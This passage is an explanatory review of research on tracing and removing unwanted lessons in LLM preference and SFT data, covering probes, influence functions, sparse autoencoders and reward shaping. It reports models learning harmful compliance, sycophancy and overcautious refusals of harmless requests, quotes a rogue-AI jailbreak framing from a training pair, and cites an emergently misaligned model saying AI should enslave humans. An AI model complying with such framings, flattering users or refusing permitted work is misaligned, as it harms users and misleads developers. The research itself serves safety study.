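In the real data, the top five pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.59. All five prompts asked for crude, sexual or mocking writing, and in each pair the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. Some of these refusals were overcautious, such as declining to write harmless satire.

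A direction can correlate with a behaviour without being related to its cause, so the researchers also added the probe to the SFT checkpoint's activations as it generated text. The checkpoint began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction. The approach extends persona vectors, a technique for finding character traits in a model's activations.

### Gradients and judges

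The main alternative to a probe is to estimate what training on an example would do to the model's parameters. Influence functions, the classical version, estimate how a measure of behaviour $\phi$ would change if one training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z)=-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi$ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the behaviour fastest, and $\nabla\ell(z)$ is the direction that raises the loss on the example fastest. The minus sign accounts for training lowering the loss. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. In a model with two parameters, let $\nabla\phi$ be (1, 1) and $\nabla\ell(z)$ be (−2, −1). Without the Hessian, the influence is 2 + 1 = 3. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter, training on the example moves that parameter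 a tenth as far, and the influence is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC, or leave it out and compare the directions of the two gradients. Xiao and Aranguri adapted LESS, which doesn't use the full Hessian. They trained a small add-on to the model on 5% of the pairs, then computed the gradient of the DPO loss for every pair and compared it with gradients from 150 artificial pairs in which the harmful response was the chosen one.

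They also had an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, score each response for toxicity from 0 to 100, then ranked the pairs by the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A judge needs no access to the model, but it can only score what its instructions describe. Scoring instruction following as well as toxicity brought no significant improvement.

| Method | Cost of ranking all the pairs |
|---|---|
| Probe | About $30 (12 hours on an H100 GPU) |
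| Gradients | About $320 (128 hours) |
| LLM judge | About $500 in API fees |

These figures leave out the cost of building the probe. That required sampling 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests, with and without formatting instructions, from both checkpoints. GPT-5-mini then graded the resulting 3.2 million responses for toxicity. The gradient method relied on the same 150 requests as the probe, but the judge did not, so the probe may not be cheaper than the judge for a single investigation. The probe is cheap if a developer already has examples of the behaviour.

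In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared influence functions with a harmfulness classifier by removing training examples and retraining the model. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. After SFT on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, Olmo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples changed little. Removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that the classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

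Influence scores therefore contain information that a harmfulness rating misses, but filtering with them was not very effective in this case. Every example in the set was bad advice, and a random 5% of them produced about as much misalignment as the whole set, so any filter left enough bad advice to cause misalignment. Scores from one model also worked less well for filtering another model's data.

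### Deleting pairs, swapping labels and dropping source models

Xiao and Aranguri retrained the SFT checkpoint on edited versions of a set of about 378,000 pairs and compared the results with a model retrained on the full set. (According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the 13B model's set had 377,700 prompts and the 7B model's 366,700, so they may have used the 13B set. The comparison is fair either way.)

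| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | The same, and a small loss in mathematics |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No clear loss in mathematics |

Removing 8% of the data eliminated well over half of the behaviour. The probe outperformed the gradients and the judge when this much data was removed, but both did better than the probe at the smallest amount tested, so it may be worse at identifying the very worst pairs. The 120 test prompts came from real users rather than Grok 4, which makes it less likely that the probe only recognised the style of its own examples. The trends also held with other formatting instructions, though on only ten prompts.

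Twenty models wrote the responses. For the last row of the table, the researchers calculated what share of each model's chosen responses fell in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs and picked the four models with the highest shares. They did this with four rankings, and each produced a different set of four models. The 84% came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 requests separately and takes the closest match.

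That result is harder to interpret than the other two. A pair survives only if both its responses come from the 16 remaining models, so if all 20 models contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000. The result is also the best of four attempts. However, a developer can drop a source model without inspecting any pairs, and can easily reuse that rule when making new data.

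The probe works less well when no small group of pairs is responsible for the behavior, and using it for attribution did not reduce sycophancy in Olmo 3. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, on SFT data, several attribution methods mostly did no better than removing examples at random.

### Why swapping did more than deleting

Deleting a pair that favours compliance only removes that push, while swapping its labels also adds a push towards refusal. Suppose 30,000 pairs favour compliance and 20,000 favour refusal. Deleting 10,000 of the compliance pairs leaves 20,000 on each side, while swapping their labels leaves 20,000 for compliance and 30,000 for refusal. In the Olmo 3 sycophancy experiment, reversing all the labels on the delta-learning pairs brought the sycophancy rate well below its level before DPO.

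Swapping is riskier than deleting when the ranking is wrong. Deleting the harmless pair B from the invented example would waste one good comparison, while swapping it would teach the model to prefer the worse answer. Some of the 30,000 pairs were probably harmless like pair B, which would explain the loss in mathematics.

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that many of the top pairs were mislabelled, but the labels may have been correct by the standard that produced them. GPT-4o scored responses on four criteria (helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following), none of which covers harm. If it gave a compliant response 5, 4, 4 and 5, and a refusal 1, 5, 5 and 1, the averages would be 4.5 and 3, and the compliant response would be chosen. A formatting instruction adds another requirement that the compliant response can meet but the refusal may not. This may be why such instructions came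 to trigger compliance. If so, adding a criterion for harm would fix the problem more directly than filtering.

### Why the refusal pairs did not prevail

The DPO model became more compliant even though the same dataset also contained pairs that taught refusal. Xiao and Aranguri found these pairs when they computed the similarity between random user prompts and random training pairs and grouped the results. In one cluster, the chosen responses complied with harmful requests, and in another they refused them.

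An imbalance between conflicting preferences is one possible reason. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) studied DPO on conflicting preferences with two older models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. The opposing terms in the loss partly cancelled. As training continued, the models fitted the majority's preferences better and the minority's worse.

The DPO loss also suggests how refusal could lose without being outnumbered. Imagine many pairs about one kind of harmful request, with compliance chosen in 60% of them. The loss is lowest when

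$$\sigma(\Delta)=0.6,\qquad \Delta=\beta\times(\text{change in the log odds of complying})$$

This gives $\Delta=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of complying are multiplied by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a model that complied 1% of the time would comply 37% of the time. If refusal is chosen in 60% of the pairs for a second kind of request, compliance with those requests would fall from 1% to 0.02%. If both kinds are equally common, the dataset has as many pairs favoring refusal as compliance, yet average compliance rises from 1% to 18%. This is because the SFT model already refused nearly everything, so the refusal pairs could reduce compliance only slightly. Real training stops well short of the lowest loss, so the actual effect would be smaller.

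### Concept Influence

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) connected probes with influence functions. An influence function usually starts from one response that shows the behaviour, and it often finds training examples that share some of its words but not its meaning. In one test, the response was violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, and the most influential groups of examples concerned topics such as legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues replaced the response's loss with the strength of a concept in the model's activations, measured along a vector $v$ much like Xiao and Aranguri's probe. The most influential groups then concerned criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories.

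They also showed that simpler probe methods are approximations of this one. If one ignores the Hessian and the way a change in parameters carries over to the activations, what remains is roughly

$$v\cdot\big[\bar a(x,y_{\text{train}})-\bar a(x,y_{\text{model}})\big]$$

This method, which the researchers call projection difference, compares the training response with the one the model would have written. The vector filter also leaves out the second term, so it needs no new responses from the model. The researchers timed each method on 1,000 examples, excluding the time needed to prepare the Hessian.

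| Method | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

Concept Influence was the best at finding the examples behind emergent misalignment in four artificial datasets. The quick methods did nearly as well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with bad medical advice, but were unreliable otherwise. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to link wrong solutions to maths problems with a model's generally malicious behaviour.

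The methods ranked differently on real data. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The most striking result therefore came from the vector filter, the simplest method, rather than from Concept Influence. The harm was also slight even before filtering, and LIMA had already shown that a small set of good examples can be enough for conversation.

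### Demonstrations that teach the wrong lesson

An example can have the right label and still push the model in an unintended direction. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) looked for such cases among 200 demonstrations for Llama 3.2 3B, made up of 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless ones. They split the model's activations into features with readable labels, such as "violent scene requests", and fitted a linear formula that uses 75 features to predict how likely the model is to begin with "I can't". They then simulated one training step on each demonstration and recorded which of the formula's weights changed.

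For example, a refusal of a sexual question mainly strengthened the link between refusing and a feature for ordinary, harmless questions, so training on it might make the model less helpful in general. The researchers removed demonstrations with misplaced effects like this and retrained the model.

| Training data | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 demonstrations | 79.5% | 97% |
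| Without those flagged by an automatic threshold | 80.0% | 96% |
| Without those flagged and then confirmed by people | 84.0% | 96% |

The 4.5-point gain amounts to nine of the 200 test prompts, and most of it came from human review. The study used one training run per condition and didn't remove an equal number of random demonstrations for comparison. The formula classified only 64% to 70% of prompts correctly. It is probably more useful for choosing examples for a person to read than for deleting examples automatically.

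### Attribution in online RL

RL has no fixed list of pairs to rank. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, October 2026) tested whether gradient methods can find the rollouts responsible for a behaviour. Its test, BehaviorTrace, plants a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B to answer one nonsense word with another, first with ten demonstrations and then with GRPO. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some rollouts that contained the second word earned a bonus. In an earlier, similar set-up, retraining without the rewarded rollouts had reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing as many random ones had changed nothing, so the rewarded rollouts were a real cause for the methods to find.

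Among rollouts from the steps in which training took place, every method performed at about chance level in identifying those that had earned the bonus. Across all steps, about 40% of the rollouts the methods ranked highest had earned it, against 9% expected by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. The bonus created the score differences that GRPO learns from, so large gradients showed when the model was learning but not what it learned.

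Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response, using new responses from saved checkpoints. By that point in training, 82% to 93% of responses contained the planted word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. The probability the model assigned to each response identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradients did. After a correction for this probability, the gradient results depended on the sample. One checkpoint scored 0.62 with one batch of responses and 0.53 with another, where 0.5 is chance.

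These tests cover a small model, one planted word and one RL algorithm, and they didn't include Xiao and Aranguri's probe. They still show that a single run is weak evidence for any attribution in RL, and that a method should at least beat a ranking by gradient size. Gradients for the planted word alone, instead of the whole response, pointed in a consistent direction in all three runs, so scoring individual tokens may work better. It is less clear how to do that for harmful compliance, which spans a whole response.

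## Inspecting a preference dataset before training: the Dolci audit

Xiao and Aranguri could trace Olmo 2's harmful compliance only after DPO had caused it, because they built their probe from the trained model's responses. Finding the problem before training would save a training run and might reveal behaviours nobody had thought to test for. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using the preference pairs in Dolci, the open data behind Olmo 3. The work comes from Goodfire, which is building the method into a product.

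DPO can produce unplanned behaviours because it trains the model on any feature that predicts which response won. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) derives this for a simplified setting in which some features determine the preference and others only correlate with it. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that the problem is worse when all the responses come from the same two models, as they do in almost half of Dolci's preference pairs.

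### Turning activations into readable features

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to describe the data in terms of concepts that the model already represents. For this they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx b+\sum_f z_f\,d_f$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations for one token and $b$ is a constant. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has a fixed direction $d_f$ and a strength $z_f$ that varies by token. Training brings the sum as close to $a$ as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B had about 65,000 features, of which about 128 were active on a typical token.

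Because so few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as religious scripture or the wording of a refusal. GPT-5-mini labelled each feature based on examples of text that activated it. The SAE captured 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci's preference pairs, so it missed some of what the model represents.

Features can also be too narrow to be useful. An SAE may have one feature for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX. The researchers therefore grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gave them 814 clusters.

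### Testing what the labels favour

The researchers ran a model that had been through SFT, but not DPO, over both responses in each of about 260,000 pairs. They then gave every pair a score for each feature cluster:

$$u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_g>0.01]-\mathbf{1}[r_g>0.01]\Big)$$

The cluster has $n$ features. Feature $g$ is active on a share $c_g$ of the tokens in the chosen response and $r_g$ of those in the rejected one, and each bracket equals 1 if the share is above 1% and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cluster has ten features related to refusing, and the prompt in a pair asks about buying drugs. The chosen response complies, and one of the ten features passes the threshold. The rejected response declines, and eight pass. The score is (1 − 8)/10 = −0.7.

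Next, they sorted the pairs into 512 topics by the features that appeared in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. If they had sorted by the difference between the two responses, a later test for that difference would only have recovered their own sorting. For each topic and feature cluster, they compared the cluster's average score inside the topic with its average outside it, which corrects for differences found throughout the dataset. For example, if the refusal score averages −0.30 among pairs about crime fiction and +0.05 elsewhere, the gap is −0.35, and the model would likely learn to comply with requests that involve crime fiction.

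The 512 topics and 814 clusters form more than 400,000 combinations, and some will stand out by chance. The researchers split the data in half and kept only the combinations whose gap had the same sign in both halves. They then ranked the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two gaps, which does more to screen out chance results, since pure noise would pass the sign check half the time.

A second version of the test groups features that occur in similar prompts, then looks for response features that the labels favour for that kind of prompt. It can pick up very narrow lessons, because a group often covers only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

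### What the pairs taught

The most serious finding was that many pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. In one pair quoted in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in an invented world without ethics, looking for someone who sells a certain substance in discreet packaging. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses.

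Other findings were much stranger. Some pairs taught the model to praise people who asked muddled physics questions, and others taught it to supply links on sensitive topics or to recognise the benchmark a question came from. One group consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas until the fish die. The chosen responses describe the scene vividly, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. Someone writing tests in advance would be unlikely to think of checking for this.

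To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, sampled responses before and after DPO, and measured how much each feature cluster changed. The predicted and actual changes matched closely in the whole-dataset test, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was 0.58 in the test that starts from prompts. A pattern found in a few hundred pairs may be too weak to change the model noticeably.

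An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it applies to features, not to the behaviours people take them to represent. The check also used prompts from Dolci, so it doesn't show how well the predictions hold for other prompts. Goodfire argues that its method is better than having a language model read the dataset, because that approach relies on guessing what training will teach. That may be right, but none of the paper's main experiments compares the two methods.

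Tests of particular behaviours support at least the direction of the predictions. After DPO, the model gave more harmful responses and got worse on all four narrow behaviours measured. In its responses to 100 prompts on sensitive topics, for example, the number of broken links rose from 37 to 412.

Average sycophancy across 15 tests hardly changed, although praise for muddled physics questions increased. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Olmo 3 7B abandoned correct answers much more often after DPO. A large change on one test can have little effect on the average, and the SFT model was already quite sycophantic.

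### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Once developers know about an unwanted lesson, they can try to train on the data without teaching it. Bhalla and colleagues start from the reweighting formula used earlier for InstructGPT, in which training multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as accuracy and praise for the user:

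$$r(x,y)=\sum_i s_i(x,y)$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so each concept contributes its own factor:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i e^{\,s_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing out the factor for an unwanted concept $u$ is the same as subtracting its score from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s_u(x,y)$$

With $\lambda=1$, the concept no longer affects training. In an invented example, two answers each have an accuracy score of 2, and one also praises the question, which adds 1. The starting model praises the question 10% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

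| λ | Reward, plain answer | Reward, answer with praise | Praise after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5% |

A value above 1 pushes the trait below its starting level, and a negative value amplifies it.

DPO has no separate reward to edit, so the correction goes inside its loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta+\lambda\,(s_u^+-s_u^-)\big)$$

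where $\Delta_\theta$ is the usual gap between the two log ratios, and $s_u^+$ and $s_u^-$ are the concept's scores in the chosen and rejected responses. The strength of a pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 minus the value of $\sigma$. At the start of ordinary DPO this is 0.5. If only the chosen response contains praise, with a score of 1, and $\lambda$ is 2, it falls to 0.12. The correction already accounts for most of the preference, which leaves less for the model to learn. If only the rejected response contains praise, the strength rises to 0.88.

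All this assumes the concepts are independent. If the detector for praise also responds to friendliness, subtracting its score will make the model less friendly too.

### Four ways to do it

The most direct method is reward shaping, which subtracts a detector's score as above. The detector might be an SAE feature or a probe.

Filtering removes either the whole examples in which the concept explains the label or only the tokens that express the concept. It can stop the data from teaching a trait, but the trait can fall below its starting level only if the remaining data lowers it.

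Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaves it out when the model is in use. To prevent a goblin habit, for example, the researchers added an instruction to use "goblin" three to six times as a colourful metaphor. The instruction already makes such answers likely, so training has to change the parameters less to produce them. Without the instruction, the model should answer normally. Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiments relied on the related effect that habits learned under a distinctive prompt mostly appeared only when that prompt was present.

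Activation steering instead makes the trait more likely by adding a vector to the model's activations during training, but not afterwards. In the math, the increase in an answer's log probability caused by the instruction or the vector replaces the concept score $s_u$.

### Planting five traits in 5% of the data

The researchers first tested these methods on five traits they had planted in Dolci: frequent mentions of goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding positions on contested questions, stiff formality and overconfidence. For each trait, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote about 5% of the demonstrations to show the trait and wrote new responses for about 5% of the preference pairs, with the trait only in the chosen response. The rewritten demonstrations were needed to avoid a version of the cold-start problem described earlier.

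This small share of the data was enough to induce every trait in Llama 3.1 8B. The goblin model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on mathematics, logic and science tests. The researchers then repeated DPO with each of the four methods.

| Method | Goblins | The four broader traits |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering tokens | Worked well | Less reliable |
| Inoculation prompting | Worked well | Mostly worked well |
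| Activation steering | Worked well | Mostly worked well |
| Reward shaping | Worked well | Mostly worked well |

Deleting tokens suits a trait like mentioning goblins, which consists of a particular word, but not overconfidence, which is spread over a whole answer and can't be captured by a short list of tokens.

The test was easy in some respects. The researchers built their detectors from examples also written by GPT-4.1-mini, and the detectors identified the traits almost perfectly. The inoculation prompts also described traits whose exact form the researchers had chosen. A developer who discovers an unwanted habit in real data will rarely have such a precise description of it.

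### Restoring refusals

On real data, the researchers tried to undo the loss of safeguards in four models. The three smaller models were trained on Dolci and the largest on Tülu 3's preference data. Each cell in the table gives the rate of harmful responses, followed in brackets by the share of harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Filtering | Steering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
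| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (88.8%) | 21.7% (98.8%) | 15.6% (96.0%) | 5.9% (82.0%) | 4.0% (84.4%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% (89.6%) | 13.2% (98.0%) | 5.8% (93.2%) | 9.4% (91.6%) | 1.4% (80.4%) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% (90.0%) | 14.3% (100%) | 5.1% (97.6%) | 11.6% (99.6%) | 3.4% (96.4%) |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% (88.4%) | 19.7% (97.6%) | 5.0% (94.0%) | 17.9% (98.4%) | 0.3% (85.6%) |

DPO made every model more compliant with both kinds of request. This was an improvement on the harmless requests, since the SFT models had refused about one in ten of them.

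Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. After filtering, every model gave harmful responses no more often than its SFT version, and still answered more harmless requests. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses much further, but made three of the four models more likely than their SFT versions to refuse harmless requests. Bhalla and colleagues consider reward shaping the most consistent method, but on these figures filtering seems better for a developer who only wants to repair the damage. With both methods, average accuracy on the general tests stayed within about a point of that of ordinary DPO.

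For the two smallest models, the researchers tried several settings of each method and reported the best, which probably makes those results look better than they should. For the larger models, they tried only one setting each of filtering and reward shaping, and both also worked well.

Inoculation prompting didn't consistently improve safety, and the researchers dropped it. The first form of steering pushed the model away from refusing while it trained on some of the chosen responses, so that training would have to strengthen refusal to compensate. But the refusal vector had less influence on the model afterwards, and the model seems to have learned to bypass the intervention. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better, and reduced Tülu 3's rate of harmful responses to 8.8% instead of 17.9%.

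### Removing one kind of formatting

DPO on Dolci also makes a model use more bold text, emojis, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. These are easy to count, so the researchers tried to remove one of these increases at a time to check whether each method changes only its target.

Token filtering and reward shaping generally worked best, often returning formatting to about its post-SFT level with little loss of accuracy. But nearly every method also reduced kinds of formatting it didn't target. For example, a probe trained to find bold text responded partly to heavy formatting in general. SAE features were more precise but removed less of the target, probably because each feature covers only some uses of bold. These side effects hardly matter for formatting, but they would matter more for a trait that overlaps with something the developer wants to keep.

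### Where the repairs fell short

The methods did worst on the narrow behaviours, as this table shows for Llama 3.1 8B. A lower figure is better in every row.

| Behaviour | SFT | DPO | Best repair | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the source benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Fan fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Links that lead nowhere | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
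| Praise for muddled physics questions (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |

Only the reduction in broken links was statistically significant. It came from deleting 9,732 pairs, nearly 4% of the dataset, whose chosen response contained a link. Removing the pairs that seemed to teach the fan fiction made that behaviour very slightly worse, and the same happened with the benchmark knowledge.

Bhalla and colleagues think that these behaviours are hard to separate from others. Praising a physics question combines a topic with a manner, and Dolci has few clearly sycophantic pairs outside physics that could help separate the two. For the fan fiction, they also found a much larger group of similar examples among the SFT demonstrations, so other preference pairs may have strengthened a habit that the model already had.

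Traits that the model could already show clearly were easier to strengthen. Increasing the weight of reward shaping made Llama 3.1 8B steadily more playful, though the model's accuracy fell roughly in proportion.

### Reading human preferences with "What's In My Human Feedback?"

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper first posted in October 2025, also uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to describe preference data. It applies them to text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of to the activations of the model to be trained. For each of seven datasets, Movva and colleagues subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair and trained a separate SAE on the differences. Each SAE had only 32 features, with about four active per pair, so a person can read the whole list.

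A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. These few features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting the labels. In one dataset that included annotators' explanations, an explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

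The method revealed contradictions between public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset, while in HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two would be training a model on opposing preferences about refusal.

Some preferences would be misleading if a model learned them too broadly. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on these preferences could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability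 even where they are relevant.

They also repaired some of the Arena data by swapping the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusing, then retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. This is a large gain from a small edit, but the test measured the reward model's judgments, not the behaviour of a language model trained on them.

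The first step of the method doesn't use labels, so a developer can check how the responses differ before paying anyone to compare them. For instance, if both responses in every pair refuse, labelling them won't reveal what people think about refusals.

### Persona vectors

A developer who already has a trait in mind can look for it with a persona vector, another tool from 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a version of the RLHF Book, explains that software can build the vector from a plain description of the trait. The software generates responses with and without the trait and takes the difference between their average activations. Developers can use the vector to monitor or steer a model, or to screen data with the projection difference described in the last section. According to the book, this screening can flag examples that an LLM-based content filter would miss.

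Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how well such vectors predict the side effects of training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using 4,000 preference pairs or 5,000 prompts with demonstrations, and measured the effect on the other values in more than 11,000 dilemmas.

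The measure is the change in how often a model acts on a value, as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. If the rate rises from 60% before training to 80% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%, so the score is 0.5. If it falls to 30% instead, it has dropped halfway to 0%, so the score is −0.5.

Persona vectors and other activation-based methods predicted these scores with a rank correlation of up to 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05, so a value's wording is almost no help in predicting which others will change with it. Even 0.45 is far below the 0.89 that Liu and colleagues estimate as the maximum for this kind of prediction, so the activation-based methods can help decide what to test but can't replace testing.

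### Predicting changes in Olmo 3's values

The study of Olmo 3's values mentioned in the last section tried something similar with whole datasets. It ranked 265 values at each stage of training, using about 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other. Protective values such as care for people who have experienced trauma rose in SFT and fell in DPO. DPO also raised values such as luxury and sexual freedom. The final RL stage changed the rankings little, probably because it rewarded only correct answers.

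To predict these changes, the researchers calculated how far a dataset's responses pointed towards each value on average, using either the model's activations or text embeddings. The predictions were generally better than chance, but the researchers called their results somewhat inconclusive. Activations worked better for DPO, and embeddings worked better for SFT. Using 1% of a dataset gave much the same result as using all of it.

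Much of the signal came from refusal. For some values, the most faithful answer to a question is a refusal. Respecting copyright, for example, can mean declining to reproduce a book. If training makes a model refuse less, it will express all of these values less, so a method that detects only the change in refusal will seem to predict changes in many values. When the researchers wrote new questions that were much less likely to prompt a refusal, the values still tended to move together, though less strongly.

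In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO on this data would make Olmo 3 safer. DPO instead made the model less safe, apparently because even the chosen responses were more harmful than what the model would have written. The Dolci audit's scores also compare only the chosen and rejected responses, so they could miss a similar problem.

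## When removing examples does not remove the behaviour: Olmo 3 and Gemini

Deleting preference pairs restored many of Olmo 2's refusals, and filtering also restored refusals in the Dolci audit. SFT demonstrations have been harder to clean. In 2026, two research groups removed the demonstrations that seemed most responsible for a behaviour and retrained the model, but the behaviour usually came back.

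J Rosser, Dohun Lee, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda studied Olmo 3 in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. A team at Google DeepMind studied Gemini and also ran experiments to find out why filtering fails.

### A scaled-down Olmo 3

Repeating the full SFT stage for every test would have taken too much compute, so the Olmo researchers made a "speed-run" version. They started from the Olmo 3 checkpoint from the end of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses 100 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then trained LoRA adapters on about 25,000 demonstrations, a 1% sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think.

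This produced a rather poor assistant. It separated its reasoning from its answer properly in 98% of responses, up from 35% before SFT. But an LLM judge scored only 49% of its responses positively as usable assistant answers. That figure was 14.5% before SFT and 98% for the published Olmo 3 Think.

The researchers picked seven behaviours that seemed to become more common during SFT:

- using bold text and other formatting
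- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers that favour the Chinese government
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked the demonstrations using methods much like those tried on Olmo 2: a probe, an LLM judge, the gradient method EK-FAC and a method that compares activations. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained from the same checkpoint and compared the result with a model trained after removing the same number of random examples.

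### A test with known bad data

Filtering may fail because the ranking methods are bad at finding the right examples. To check this, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, but training on the conversations alone did not.

In the standard demonstration of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated questions (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). One answer, quoted in the blog post *Emergent Misalignment*, was that AI should enslave humans. Researchers have since produced the effect in many models, using bad advice, RL and even harmless-looking data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes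 a strict definition, under which the bad behaviour must appear outside the subject of the training data and must not be a mere loss of ability. If a model were trained on bad financial advice, reckless advice about savings would not count, but a wish to enslave humanity would.

In each row of the table except the first, the researchers removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Bad advice among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
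|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| By the known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad advice, and the 163 examples it missed did no measurable harm. The probe left 1,417 bad examples in place but still removed most of the misalignment. EK-FAC found slightly more bad advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so some bad examples probably contribute more to misalignment than others.

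Most of the methods can therefore find harmful data when it is plainly different from the rest. But the test was easy, because half the data was bad and the researchers knew how many examples to remove.

### What happened to the seven behaviours

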